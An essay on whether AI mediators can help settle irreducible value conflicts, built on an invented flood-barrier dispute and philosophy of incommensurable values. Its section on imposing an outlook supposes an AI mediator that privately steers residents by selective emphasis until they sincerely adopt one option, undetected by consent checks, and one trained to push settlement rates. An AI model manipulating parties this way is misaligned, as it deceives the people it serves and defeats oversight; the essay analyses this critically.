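# Whether AI systems can mediate irreducible value conflicts without imposing one outlook

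## What it means to mediate a conflict of values

In mediation, a third party helps people settle a dispute but has no power to decide it. People turn to mediators over divorces, noisy neighbours, workplace complaints and commercial claims. In the 2020s, researchers and companies began to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do part of this work by reading what each side has written and drafting terms that both might accept.

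Some disputes are hard to mediate, whoever the mediator is. Two sides may want different things because they hold different values, and they may share no scale for weighing those values against each other. Facts and bargaining then can't fully resolve the disagreement, so whatever settles it has to come from somewhere else, possibly from the mediator. An outlook is a set of values together with a view of how much each counts against the others. Human mediators have one, and training can make an AI system's answers lean towards one. The question is whether such a system can help people reach a settlement without its own outlook, or its makers', deciding the result.

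### An invented case

The following case is invented. Ten residents must decide on a flood barrier whose direct line crosses a burial ground. Six of them put safety first. The other four are descendants of the people buried there. They have five options:

- **A:** build along the direct line and move the graves without ceremony.
- **B:** build along the direct line and put the descendants in charge of the reburial.
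- **C:** build a longer, weaker barrier round the burial ground.
- **D:** build no barrier yet, and raise the houses.
- **E:** never build a barrier.

No option keeps the full strength of the direct line and also leaves the graves where they are. The four descendants are residents too and have their own reasons to fear a flood, and the six may also care about the dead. They disagree about how much each consideration should count when they cannot have both in full.

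### Facts, interests and values

Mediators sort disputes by cause because the cause affects what will help. A widely taught scheme by the mediator Christopher Moore, which appears in the University of Western Ontario's *Sources of Conflict*, has five overlapping categories: data, interests, values, relationships and structures. Bad feeling between neighbours (a relationship conflict) or unequal power (a structural one) could make the barrier dispute worse, but the important distinction here is between facts, interests and values.

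The residents might disagree about facts, such as how much weaker option C is. For such conflicts, a training sheet from the Southern Rural Development Center (2023) recommends that the parties agree on which data matter and how to collect them, and bring in an outside expert if they get stuck. An engineer could settle much of the barrier dispute.

The households might also have conflicting interests. Somebody has to pay for raising the houses in option D, and each household would prefer that another one pay. The usual remedy is a trade in which one household waits longer for a larger grant and another gets a smaller grant sooner. *Nature conservation versus climate protection*, a paper on whether people accept climate measures, treats such conflicts as basically negotiable, as long as they don't stem from conflicting values.

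Illes (2021) defines a value conflict roughly as a disagreement that people have because they hold different values dear. Trading tends to fail in these conflicts. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, a study of how Dutch mediators handle them, Illes draws on earlier experiments to report that people in value conflicts look less for solutions that benefit both sides, expect one side's gain to be the other's loss, and often find a compromise or trade-off unacceptable in itself. If the four descendants are offered money to accept option A, they may well take it as an insult, and a bigger sum as a bigger insult. Slides for a 2021 course on MIT OpenCourseWare call value disputes "often irreconcilable" for this reason, though people do sometimes find terms they can live with while their values stay opposed.

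Real disputes usually mix conflicts over values with practical ones, and the mixture can be hard to see at first. Illes opens with the case of a man who complained about his neighbours' late-night noise. Mediation revealed that he was really reporting domestic violence, which his culture condemned and his neighbour's culture treated as more commonplace. The woman wanted him to stay out of it. An agreement on quiet hours would have settled the noise complaint but left the disagreement about the violence unaddressed. The barrier dispute is also mixed, and a mediator who spent every session on engineering would make a similar mistake.

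### What makes a value conflict irreducible

Suppose the engineers have reported, all ten residents accept the figures, and there is enough money for any of the options. If the six and the four still disagree, their conflict is one of values. *Moral Pluralism and Conflict* (Ferrell, 2014) divides such a conflict into two components. Incompatibility starts the conflict, because the residents cannot have one value in full without giving up some of the other. The lack of a common measure makes it hard to end, because nobody can show how much safety is worth a given amount of duty to the dead. A value conflict is irreducible when both conditions hold, so that better information and fairer compensation would not resolve it.

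Ferrell borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel a distinction between milder and harsher forms of incompatibility between values. In the milder form, a person can't pursue both values but can choose one without condemning the other. Nobody can live both a rural and an urban life, for example, but a city-dweller need not think the farmer wrong. In the harsher form, holding one value means condemning the other, and Ferrell's example is perfect liberty and perfect equality. The barrier dispute looks like the milder form, because people can want a strong barrier without contempt for the graves, even though the two aims compete for the same strip of ground. This gives a mediator more options than a dispute in which each side thinks the other's value is itself an evil.

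Ferrell also argues that political theorists cannot handle value conflicts by treating values as preferences and ranking them, because the value that matters more changes with the context. This argument works against a ranking of values meant to hold everywhere. It is less effective against a resident's ranking of five options for one river, because she can put C above B without having any view on how safety and piety compare in general. This difference has some practical importance because AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group and predicts how each member would rank them, need only rankings of specific options.

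Irreducible conflict is an idea from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can conflict and do not reduce to one. The opposite view, value monism, holds that all values reduce to a single one, or that a single one measures them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that many utilitarians are monists who take well-being to be the only basic value and think friendship or knowledge is valuable because it contributes to well-being. A monist of this kind would compare the grief a proper reburial would prevent with the expected flood damage and choose the option with the best total, a calculation that would be hard but would have an answer.

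Pluralists reply that a person can reasonably regret what she gave up even when she chose rightly, as Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued. If safety and duty to the dead were amounts of the same thing, someone who chose the larger amount would have lost nothing. Yet the residents could be right to build the barrier and still lose something that dry houses do not replace. Thomas Hurka answered for the monists that someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person, rather than five to another, can regret that the second person got none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the exchange an impasse, because Hurka has explained a regret without showing that the loss behind it is a moral one. Regret therefore supports pluralism but falls well short of proving it.

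Pluralism also differs from relativism, which holds that values are valid only relative to a culture or an outlook. For a relativist, the duty to the dead might bind only the four descendants. A pluralist can say that this duty and the demands of safety both bind all ten residents, and that anyone who denies either is mistaken. Pluralism does not imply that every system of values is equally true, so a mediator can be a pluralist without accepting whatever a party asserts in the name of its values.

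A mediator can avoid taking a side between monism and pluralism by starting from a weaker premise, that these particular parties do not accept a common scale. Working out the utilitarian sum and presenting it as the fair settlement would take the monist side. Insisting on pluralism would also take a side, since one of the six might be a convinced utilitarian. Trainor took roughly this approach in studying the dispute over the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument in southern Utah. According to Trainor, people see the values at stake there as having no common metric because the values belong to different realms, each with its own idea of what it means to value something. Trainor thinks collaborative discussion can take account of such values without a shared metric, but grants that it has theoretical and practical difficulties.

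### Mediators, arbitrators, advisers and decision-makers

A mediator is a third party that helps disputants reach their own settlement and has no power to decide for them. The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty in force since 2020, makes mediated settlements of cross-border commercial disputes enforceable. Morris-Sharma (2025), who chaired the treaty negotiations, explains in the lecture *The Singapore Convention on Mediation* that the treaty defines a mediator as lacking "the authority to impose a solution". An arbitrator has that authority because the parties have agreed to accept the award. The treaty would not cover a local dispute about a flood barrier, but its definition of a mediator still applies.

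The definition is also broad. It covers facilitative mediators, who help the parties talk, and evaluative mediators, who give a view on the merits, so someone can voice an opinion and still be a mediator.

An adviser tells someone what to do, and often works for one side. Lawyers who mediate have to keep mediating separate from advising, and the New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* discusses an ethics opinion that requires them to make the difference clear to parties who have no lawyer of their own. This is because people are less guarded with a neutral person and expect a straight assessment, so mediators may not exaggerate the way advocates can. A decision-maker, such as an official with legal power to build the barrier, does not need agreement from the ten.

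An AI system's role depends on how people use it, whatever its makers call it, and the same model can fill several roles. If one descendant asks a chatbot how to resist option A, it is her adviser. If all ten paste in their views and ask for common ground, it is a mediator. If someone then builds what it recommended without consulting the residents again, it has in effect become the decision-maker.

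AI systems already fill several of these roles. Speakers at a 2025 summit of the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School described AI tools that help people negotiate for themselves and for others. Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* reports a British professional body's warning about divorce decisions. Arbitrators and the lawyers who work with them also use AI, and according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who use it regularly trust it more than those who do not. This comparison does not establish the title's claim that trust grows with experience, because people who already trusted AI may have used it more. In mediation itself, the Habermas Machine is a research system, but companies are now selling products. Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform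 on December 4 that is meant to let businesses, customers and AI agents settle disputes by agreement and mediation.

### Three ways of imposing an outlook

A mediator can impose an outlook even without the power to decide. It does this when its own weighing of values determines the outcome, the procedure or the parties' later views, and a party could not see, contest or refuse that weighing. The last condition leaves room for a mediator to give its honest opinion. If it tells the ten residents that it would choose B, gives its reasons, and leaves them free to reject the suggestion, it has not imposed its outlook.

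An AI mediator could most obviously impose an outlook through the settlement it proposes. Suppose the residents ask an AI system for a fair settlement, and it returns a well-written draft built around option B, which it describes as balanced. B may be a good choice, but if the weighing that made B seem balanced and C too risky lies in the system's training, the residents cannot inspect it. The four descendants may sign because they believe a neutral party looked and found nothing better for them. The Singapore Convention has a remedy for this problem when the mediator is human. As Morris-Sharma explains, a court may refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards, or hid circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about impartiality, and this had a material undue influence on a party. The remedy is hard to apply to AI because, while a human mediator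 knows that she owns land behind the proposed barrier, the company behind an AI mediator may not know which way its system leans on burial grounds, and so has nothing to disclose.

Pressure to agree can also determine the outcome. *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, as printed by the Idaho State Bar, forbid mediators to undermine the parties' self-determination for reasons such as higher settlement rates. Higher settlement rates tempt human mediators, and an AI system could be trained directly to achieve them.

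A mediator's choice of procedure can also favour some values over others, though less conspicuously. Asking the ten residents "How should we move the graves?" rules out options C, D and E before anyone speaks. Under a simple majority rule, the six can adopt A over the objections of all four descendants. If the decision must be unanimous, any one resident can block everything. The arguments for each of these rules appeal to values, so a mediator that picks a rule without discussion also picks among those values. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, observes that conflicts are likely when groups feel that a decision process ignores their values.

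Even standard professional advice can favor one side. The Southern Rural Development Center suggests that people in a value conflict avoid defining the problem in terms of values. Illes cites some evidence for this, an experiment in which people saw more common ground when the same disagreement was presented as a matter of interests. In the barrier dispute, though, that framing makes the burial ground one more construction cost, which is much closer to how the six see it than to how the four do.

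Human mediators do not set a very high standard for keeping their own outlook out of a conflict. The 19 whom Illes interviewed mentioned 66 techniques in total. Asked why they chose a technique, 11 referred to their analysis of the conflict, 7 to what suited their own personality and 4 to intuition. One of the 19 mentioned keeping the mediator's own values and norms out of the mediation. The interviews are a small sample and record what mediators remember doing, so they are weak evidence of how often a mediator's outlook shaped a result. But they do suggest that professional mediators seldom consider the risk of imposing their outlook when they choose a technique.

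The remaining option is to change the parties' minds. In the Program on Negotiation's *How to Negotiate When Values Are at Stake* (2010), Lawrence Susskind of MIT describes four ways to proceed in a value dispute. Three leave the values alone: dealing with the interests separately, helping each side describe the other's view accurately, and appealing to a value both share. The fourth is to question each other's values "with the goal of possibly altering beliefs". Susskind says such changes of belief happen all the time.

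It is ordinary persuasion when the residents change one another's minds across a table. It is different when an AI mediator talks to each of them in private, keeps returning to the danger of drowning with the four descendants, and never raises the graves with the six. After a few weeks the four may sincerely want option A. They would vote for it, sign it and say that the mediator had listened to them, so any check based on their consent or satisfaction would miss the problem. Detecting it would require a record of what the four believed beforehand and what the system told them. Even then, a change of mind alone would prove little, because an engineer's report that the direct line was the only safe one might have persuaded all four just as fully, for a reason they could check.

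## Recognising a conflict that no single measure can settle

A mediator has to recognise an irreducible conflict before it can treat it differently from other conflicts. Suppose one of the ten residents can't choose between option B (the direct line, with the descendants in charge of the reburial) and option C (the longer, weaker barrier round the burial ground). She may think the two are equally good, she may not have followed the flood figures, or she may understand everything and still have no way to weigh safety against the graves. In each case she would tell the mediator "I can't decide", but the right response might be a coin toss in the first case, an hour with an engineer in the second, and neither in the third.

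### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test that can rule out the possibility that two options are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets it out in numbered steps. If the resident takes it, they look like this:

1. She judges that neither B nor C is better than the other, all things considered.
2. The engineers offer B+, which is B with a slightly stronger wall. She agrees that B+ is better than B.
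3. She compares B+ with C, and still finds that neither is better.
4. If B and C were exactly equal, anything better than B would also be better than C. B+ is better than B and isn't better than C, so B and C are not equal.
5. B is therefore not better than C, not worse than C, and not equal to it.

Step 4 relies on the principle that equally good things can stand in for each other in any comparison. Heights obey it: if two people are exactly the same height, anyone taller than one of them is taller than the other. Options that break the pattern are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal. (Chang herself uses "incommensurable" for things that have no common unit of measurement. This is a weaker condition, because people can rank things without a unit. Nobody can say how many slices of apple pie a lifetime achievement is worth, but the achievement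 is clearly better.)

The improvement has to be large enough for the resident to notice, and it has to concern what she is comparing. If B+ came with a cash gift, her answers might reflect her feelings about the money. The test is also informative only if the stronger wall doesn't tip her towards B. If it does, B and C may have been equal, or B may already have been slightly better without her noticing.

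### What the result might mean

Even when the test rules out equality, it doesn't explain why the resident can't decide. She may not know how the options compare. According to epistemicism, B is better than C, worse or equal, and she can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites a 2022 defence of this view by Forrester. An epistemicist can accept that the resident answered sincerely but deny that all her answers are true. Perhaps C is better than B by more than the stronger wall adds, and she can't detect the difference.

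Chang replies with a case in which the person choosing lacks no relevant information. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. The only question is which tastes better to her right now, and her own judgement more or less settles that. The case is a good argument that ignorance can't explain every hard choice, but it is weaker when applied to flood barriers, because nobody has the same authority over whether safety outweighs a duty to the dead. Chang adds that people can be practically certain of a judgement without knowing it to be true, as when someone is sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. Chang concedes that such certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake.

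Monists have their own reason to favour the ignorance explanation, because if a single value measures both options, a resident who can't rank them has only an incomplete estimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics (Regan, and later Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl) argued that our concepts or our language rule out incommensurable options. One version of the argument holds that, of any two things, one must be at least as good as the other because of how comparative words work. On this view, the resident must have made a mistake at step 1 or step 3. Monism doesn't strictly rule out incomparable options, though. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and Chang has pointed out that even a single value of that kind might produce options nobody can compare.

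Another explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. John Broome and others think "better than" works the same way, so B and C could be a borderline case. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test cannot distinguish this from incomparability. Chang rejects the vagueness explanation because people may settle a borderline case by sharpening the word however they like, but they don't seem free to settle a hard choice that way. Her objection persuades only those who share this intuition, and some philosophers who accept incommensurable options don't share it in every case.

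If the explanation is neither ignorance nor vagueness, B and C may be incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang thinks this goes too far, since people do reach reasoned decisions in hard choices. She calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, starts from Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*,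 objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", just as someone could argue, removing one grain at a time, that a single grain of sand is a heap.

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz 2021) offers a mediator a more useful account. When options do well on different criteria, a range of weights for those criteria is typically acceptable, and each set of weights produces a permissible ranking. Option B is better than option C only if every permissible ranking puts B above C. If permissible rankings disagree, B and C are incommensurable, and the extent of the disagreement determines the degree of incommensurability. Einstein's genius is hard to compare with Bach's, perhaps a little easier to compare with Chopin's, and easy to compare with Salieri's. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when nearly all permissible rankings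 favour it. They don't claim to have refuted the vagueness view, and they allow that the boundaries of the permissible set may be vague.

Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury, who might be several people or conflicting inclinations in one person's head. The small-improvement test, however, examines only one person's judgement at a time. If the six residents were all sure that B is better and the four descendants were all sure that C is, none of them would hesitate, so the test would detect nothing even though the group was deadlocked. If both rankings are permissible, the options are incommensurable and neither side has made an error. A mediator therefore can't rely on hesitation to recognise such a conflict.

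### Why an optimiser never finds a choice hard

The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that current AI agents cannot recognise when a conflict has no single measure that can settle it. He calls this the identification problem. His argument concerns agents that pursue several objectives at once, usually by one of two methods.

The more common method is a weighted sum. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, B scores 8 for safety and 3 for respect for the graves, while C scores 4 and 8. (These scores are invented, like the case.) If safety has weight *w* and respect for the graves has weight 1 − *w*, then:

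- B's total is 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*.
- C's total is 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*.

For any given *w*, one total is higher or they are equal, so the method presupposes a complete ranking. It also can't reproduce the resident's answers. When *w* is 5/9, the totals are equal at about 5.8 each, and the slightest increase in B's safety gives B the higher total. Driverless cars choose their paths using similar weighted sums of safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Wang notes that engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about risk.

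The alternative is to compute the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one value without loss to the other. This helps to discard options. Option A, which moves the graves without ceremony, provides the same wall as B with less respect for the dead, so it drops out on these two values, while B and C remain. But the frontier doesn't show how people compare the options on it. A line of sandbags round the burial ground that scores 1 for safety and 8.1 for the graves would be on the frontier because it beats C by a tenth of a point on the graves, yet almost anyone would prefer C. The frontier also can't distinguish incommensurability from indifference. In Wang's example, a shopper chooses between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Both bundles are on the frontier whether the shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

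Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Bertsimas and colleagues that shows how a frontier can be useful. They simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances. They could then identify the rules that were worse than another rule on some measure and better on none, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. They had decided beforehand that this choice wasn't theirs to make, and the program played no part in identifying it as hard.

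### Whether language models can make the diagnosis

Wang accepts that his argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models. If a resident asks one about B and C, it can tell her that the choice is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as finding the choice hard, because the model is predicting text in the role of a decision-maker and none of the objectives are its own. He also reviews research that treats language models as decision-makers. Some of those studies assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Others look for conflicts between principles, but such a conflict shows only that each option is better in some way. Wang concludes that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incommensurable.

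A model might still learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable. Wang thinks this is possible in theory but unlikely in practice, because records of what people chose don't show which choices were incommensurable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, may have picked at random, or may have had no preference until she thought longer about it. The training data looks the same in all three cases. Developers could ask people to label choices as incommensurable, but few people know the concept, and a panel of experts would not be representative. Measuring the model's uncertainty doesn't help either, since a model can be evenly split because it lacks information or because the options are equal.

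Much of this is less of a problem for a mediator than for an agent that decides. A mediator needs to find out whether the residents find the choice between B and C hard, and it can ask them. It doesn't have to find the choice hard itself, because it isn't supposed to make it. Taking ten people through the small-improvement test, with follow-up questions, avoids most of Wang's difficulties with large datasets. By Wang's account of the literature, no study has shown whether a language model would do this well.

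The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason why the model should ask rather than try to infer the answer. Facts support one another. Anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris, so a model could in principle use some facts to fill gaps in its training data and correct errors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has cited this "relatively simple web of truth" as grounds for optimism about AI. Queloz argues that, if pluralists are right, truths about values don't fit together in this way. Knowing how a hundred other towns had weighed flood risk against burial grounds would then help a model infer this town's answer much less than a hundred maps would help it infer a location. Making the model's values consistent could even be harmful, because the conflicts a developer removes may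 be real.

Queloz discusses a system called Kaleido that represents value conflicts openly. Given a description of a situation, it generates a hundred considerations, filters them for relevance, and records whether each one supports or opposes the action. This could remind the six of something they had overlooked. But Kaleido's developers trained it on text from GPT-4, so its relevance scores measure how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration, not how much it matters to the person who has to act. Queloz thinks that person should judge importance herself, even if a model could predict her judgement perfectly, because she still has to decide whether to act on the prediction. His argument depends on pluralism, which a monist would deny. A simpler reason for a mediator to leave these judgements to the residents is that the settlement is supposed to be theirs.

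### An ensemble for the flood barrier

Wang suggests a possible remedy for the identification problem. He builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury and on a technique called an ensemble, in which several models work on the same problem. Ordinary ensembles combine the models' answers by voting, but Wang's would require unanimity among several weighted sums with slightly different weights. The system prefers an option if every sum favours it, and otherwise reports that the choice is hard.

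The smallest possible ensemble for the barrier has two models, one giving safety a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.7:

| Weight on safety | B (8, 3) | C (4, 8) | B with safety raised to 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.85 |

C ranks highest in the first row and B in the second, so the system classifies the choice as hard. After B's safety is raised to 8.5, the models still rank different options first, a result that a single weighted sum could not produce.

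A mediator can also use the ensemble to find where an offer could be improved. On a ten-point scale, no increase in B's safety score would make B win under both weights. But if a better plan for the reburial raised B's score for respect from 3 to 5.5, B would win 6.5 to 6.4 under one weight and 7.25 to 5.2 under the other. A mediator that saw this would spend its next session on the reburial rather than the height of the wall.

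One weakness is that an ensemble can hardly ever report that two different options are equal. If two models weight two values differently, both produce a tie only when the options have identical scores on each value. Residents who are indifferent between B and C would therefore get the same report as residents who are torn. Wang offers the ensemble as a conceptual sketch and hasn't tested it.

### Who sets the permitted range

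The bigger difficulty is the choice of weights. If the two models had used 0.6 and 0.8, B would have won both times, by 6.0 to 5.6 and by 7.0 to 4.8. With 0.3 and 0.5, C would have won both times, by 6.8 to 4.5 and by 6.0 to 5.5. In either case the system would have reported a clear preference and no conflict. Whoever sets the range of weights therefore decides whether there is a conflict to mediate, and can impose an outlook without recommending an option.

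Engineers could set the range, as they do for driverless cars, but their training doesn't qualify them to say how little the dead may count. Moral philosophers might seem better qualified, but Wang worries that letting a small group of experts label hard choices would lack democratic legitimacy, and the same worry applies here. Hájek and Rabinowicz face a related question about how much each set of rankings should count, and they answer it by working backwards from the value judgements that "we" already accept. This is reasonable for someone describing her own values, but in a mediation the six and the four don't accept the same judgements, so the answer depends on whose judgements the mediator starts from.

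The residents could set the range themselves, from the lowest weight any of them gives to safety up to the highest. This is probably the most defensible choice, but if a single resident gives safety no weight, no improvement to the wall in B could produce unanimity. Excluding him means judging that his weighting is unreasonable, and a mediator that makes this judgement alone is again imposing its own outlook. The other residents could make that judgement openly, though he might reasonably object to being outvoted on whether his values count.

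A mediator could avoid setting a range by reporting the point at which the answer changes. B overtakes C when safety counts for more than five ninths of the total, or about 56 per cent. The residents can argue about that figure, and each can see whether the weight she gives safety is above or below it. They would still be relying on the scores and on the assumption that adding them makes sense. The descendants might dispute B's score of 3 for respect, or refuse to score the graves at all.

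### Handing the choice back to people

Wang argues that a system that recognises a hard choice still faces a resolution problem. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If he had tossed a coin, he would have picked an option but still had no preference. To resolve the choice in Wang's sense, he had to deliberate until he preferred one option, which would have changed his priorities and, to some extent, himself. Wang claims that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its own objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but only under rules that people designed for human purposes. Wang presents this claim as the state of expert knowledge and does not claim to have proved it.

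An agent that has to act alone may need this ability, although Wang warns that an agent free to change its objectives might change them for the worse. A mediator is better off without this ability, because if it chose between B and C by revising its own priorities and then drafted a settlement to match, its outlook would have decided the result.

Chang's *Human in the Loop!* proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and leave them to people. In a passage Wang quotes, it says the machine should "halt its processing and await human input". Chang thinks that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, a coin toss is always permissible when they are incomparable or when it is uncertain or indeterminate which is better, but never when they are on a par. In that case the person has to commit to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. In an interview, Cherwell's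 *Ruth Chang* (2026), she rejected the idea that systems which can't recognise hard choices would still be fine in most cases, and compared them to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may not be a bad one, but a child who follows her parents in everything gives up some of her own rational agency. The interview also reports her view that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par already distorts people's values, and that a system acting on such rankings at scale is misaligned with those values.

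Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about redesign. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. Goodman argues that options on a par can't be reduced like this, and that developers face such options before their system makes any decisions. If they want a fair hiring program, they must first choose a definition of fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three natural conditions for fairness generally can't all hold at once, even approximately. Goodman thinks the competing definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. Someone who wants a mediator to be fair to all ten residents faces the same kind of choice before the residents have said anything.

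Wang criticises both of them. They don't discuss modern language models, which came into wide use only after Goodman wrote. They define hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, and Wang doubts that an AI system responds to reasons at all. They also don't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices, when people have long accepted decisions from ordinary computer programs that can't. And stopping to ask a person would defeat the purpose of a driverless car, which may meet many hard choices on one journey.

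The point about speed is a good one for cars but matters little here, since the residents have months and are already taking part. Wang says that the problem deserves most attention where an agent doesn't have to choose often or fast. Applying Chang's proposal to mediation raises a different problem, because she describes one person who settles the matter by committing. If a system returns the choice between B and C to the residents, the six may commit to safety and the four to the graves. Each side would then have more reason to hold out. Returning the choice keeps the system's outlook out of the decision, but the residents still need some way to reach a settlement.

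### Mistaking facts for values, and values for costs

A system that looks for value conflicts can mistake a factual disagreement for one. Suppose all ten residents would give safety a weight of 0.55, so that B totals 5.75. Nobody has surveyed the ground for option C, so its safety score could be anywhere from 2 to 7 and its total anywhere from 4.7 to 7.45. Residents who trust the longer barrier prefer C, and the others prefer B. Raising B's safety score to 8.5 lifts its total only to about 6.0, so a small improvement to B doesn't end the disagreement. From the outside this looks exactly like the ensemble's hard choice, although the residents agree completely about values.

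A mediator who told these residents that both sides had valid perspectives would sound fair but do harm, because the residents might choose C out of respect for each other's values when a survey would have shown that it was likely to fail. Goodman argues that persistent disagreement isn't enough to show that a question is contested in the way fairness is. People still argue about whether vaccines cause autism, for example, even though one side is wrong. According to Queloz, a conflict between two factual beliefs is evidence that at least one is mistaken, so people should become less confident until they find the error. But two beliefs about values can conflict and both be true, and people can still feel regret over the one that loses out.

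To check this, the mediator can ask each resident which option she would choose if C's strength were known to be 2, and which if it were known to be 7. If the residents all switch together, they need a surveyor to measure C's strength. If they still disagree when they imagine the same figure, they probably have a conflict of values. These answers are hypothetical, and someone strongly attached to the graves may find it hard to imagine the bad figure sincerely, so the survey is still worth paying for.

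The opposite error is to score a value dispute as costs and benefits. A system could price the flood damage that B prevents, subtract the cost of the reburial and a payment to the descendants, and report that B is better. That result is only as reliable as the price it puts on disturbing the graves. Chang argues that if options often lack a common unit of value, cost-benefit analysis is inaccurate at best and fundamentally misguided at worst. The result would support the six and make the four seem to be disputing the arithmetic.

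Joseph Raz's work helps explain why the descendants might object to any price, however high. In an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks the offer causes indignation because refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of having that kind of relationship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any sum. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in. Even if she is right, the descendants take part in such a convention, and the mediator has to deal with them as they are. If doubling the payment insults them more, the calculation probably misrepresents their objection, although a shrewd bargainer might fake the same anger.

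## What value pluralists count as a fair settlement

Suppose the mediator returns the choice between B and C to the ten residents, who are still split six to four and ask for help finding a fair settlement. Pluralists agree that no formula will produce one, but they disagree about what would make it fair. Some judge a settlement by its terms, and others mainly by how the residents reached it. A mediator that adopts one of these standards without saying so has let its own outlook shape the procedure.

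### Trade-offs that avert the worst

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin attacked the belief that all good things must be compatible in the end. He argued that experience gives no grounds for it, since justice can conflict with generosity, and public loyalties with private ones. He also thought the belief dangerous, because people certain that a perfect harmony lies ahead will accept almost any sacrifice to reach it. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he added that "every choice may entail an irreparable loss".

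In *A Message to the 21st Century*, a short credo he wrote for a degree ceremony in 1994, Berlin (2014) recommended compromises and trade-offs "if the worst is not to happen". People might give up some liberty to gain some equality, for example, or temper justice with compassion. The aim is to stop one form of life from crushing its rivals. Berlin admitted that young idealists would find this advice tame.

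A mediator following Berlin would start with what each side most fears. For the six that is probably E, which leaves the town to flood for good, and for the four it is A, which moves the graves without ceremony. After ruling out A and E, the mediator would look for a trade among the rest, perhaps B with the descendants choosing the new ground and the date of the move, or C with some of D's money for raising the most exposed houses. It would also have to describe the result honestly, because presenting B as good for everyone would hide the loss of the graves.

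Berlin's advice to "weigh and measure" is hard to apply because it doesn't tell a mediator how much of one thing to trade for another. In the 1958 lecture he also rejects the idea that a slide rule could make moral decisions. The two remarks are consistent, since a resident can weigh B against C without a scale for safety and piety in general. Averting the worst can also require a mediator to use its own outlook. If one descendant believes that moving the dead at all is the worst thing that could happen, B is no compromise for her, and the mediator may have to judge whether her worst outcome is worse than a flooded house.

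### Hearing both sides

Stuart Hampshire shared Berlin's view that conflict is permanent, but he thought that people who disagree about everything else could still share one kind of fairness. *Justice Is Conflict* (Hampshire, 1996) separates justice in outcomes from justice in procedure. Ideas about just distribution or punishment depend on a person's conception of the good, so they will always vary. But a procedure that decides between two sides after hearing only one is unjust "always and everywhere". Lawyers call this principle *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". A just procedure also needs an institution with recognised rules, such as a court or a parliament, though the rules are accidents of history. Even a duel can be fair in this sense, and people have always distinguished dying in a duel from dying in a pub brawl.

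Hampshire argues that even someone who rejects liberal values has reason to care about this principle, because she already follows it when she thinks. Children watch adults assert things and contradict each other, and they learn to carry on the same argument silently. An adult goes over the reasons on each side before deciding what to do, however dogmatic her values are. He calls this "a kind of transcendental argument", meaning that it appeals to something anyone must already accept to reason about action.

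A mediator following Hampshire would let the four descendants speak in their own terms before drafting anything. His example is a Catholic in Belfast who chalks "Remember 1689" on a wall. A liberal replies that the past can't be repaired and it would be more reasonable to start from now. The Catholic answers that this asks his community to forget who they are. A mediator that urged the descendants to concentrate on the river's future would be making the liberal's mistake. Hampshire also thought a democratic constitution is valuable mainly because it defends minorities, so the four should get enough time and help to make their case even though the six could outvote them. His view that institutions earn respect through long use puts a new AI mediator at a disadvantage. People who detest a decision may still accept it from a council they have known all their lives, but they have no such habit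 with new software.

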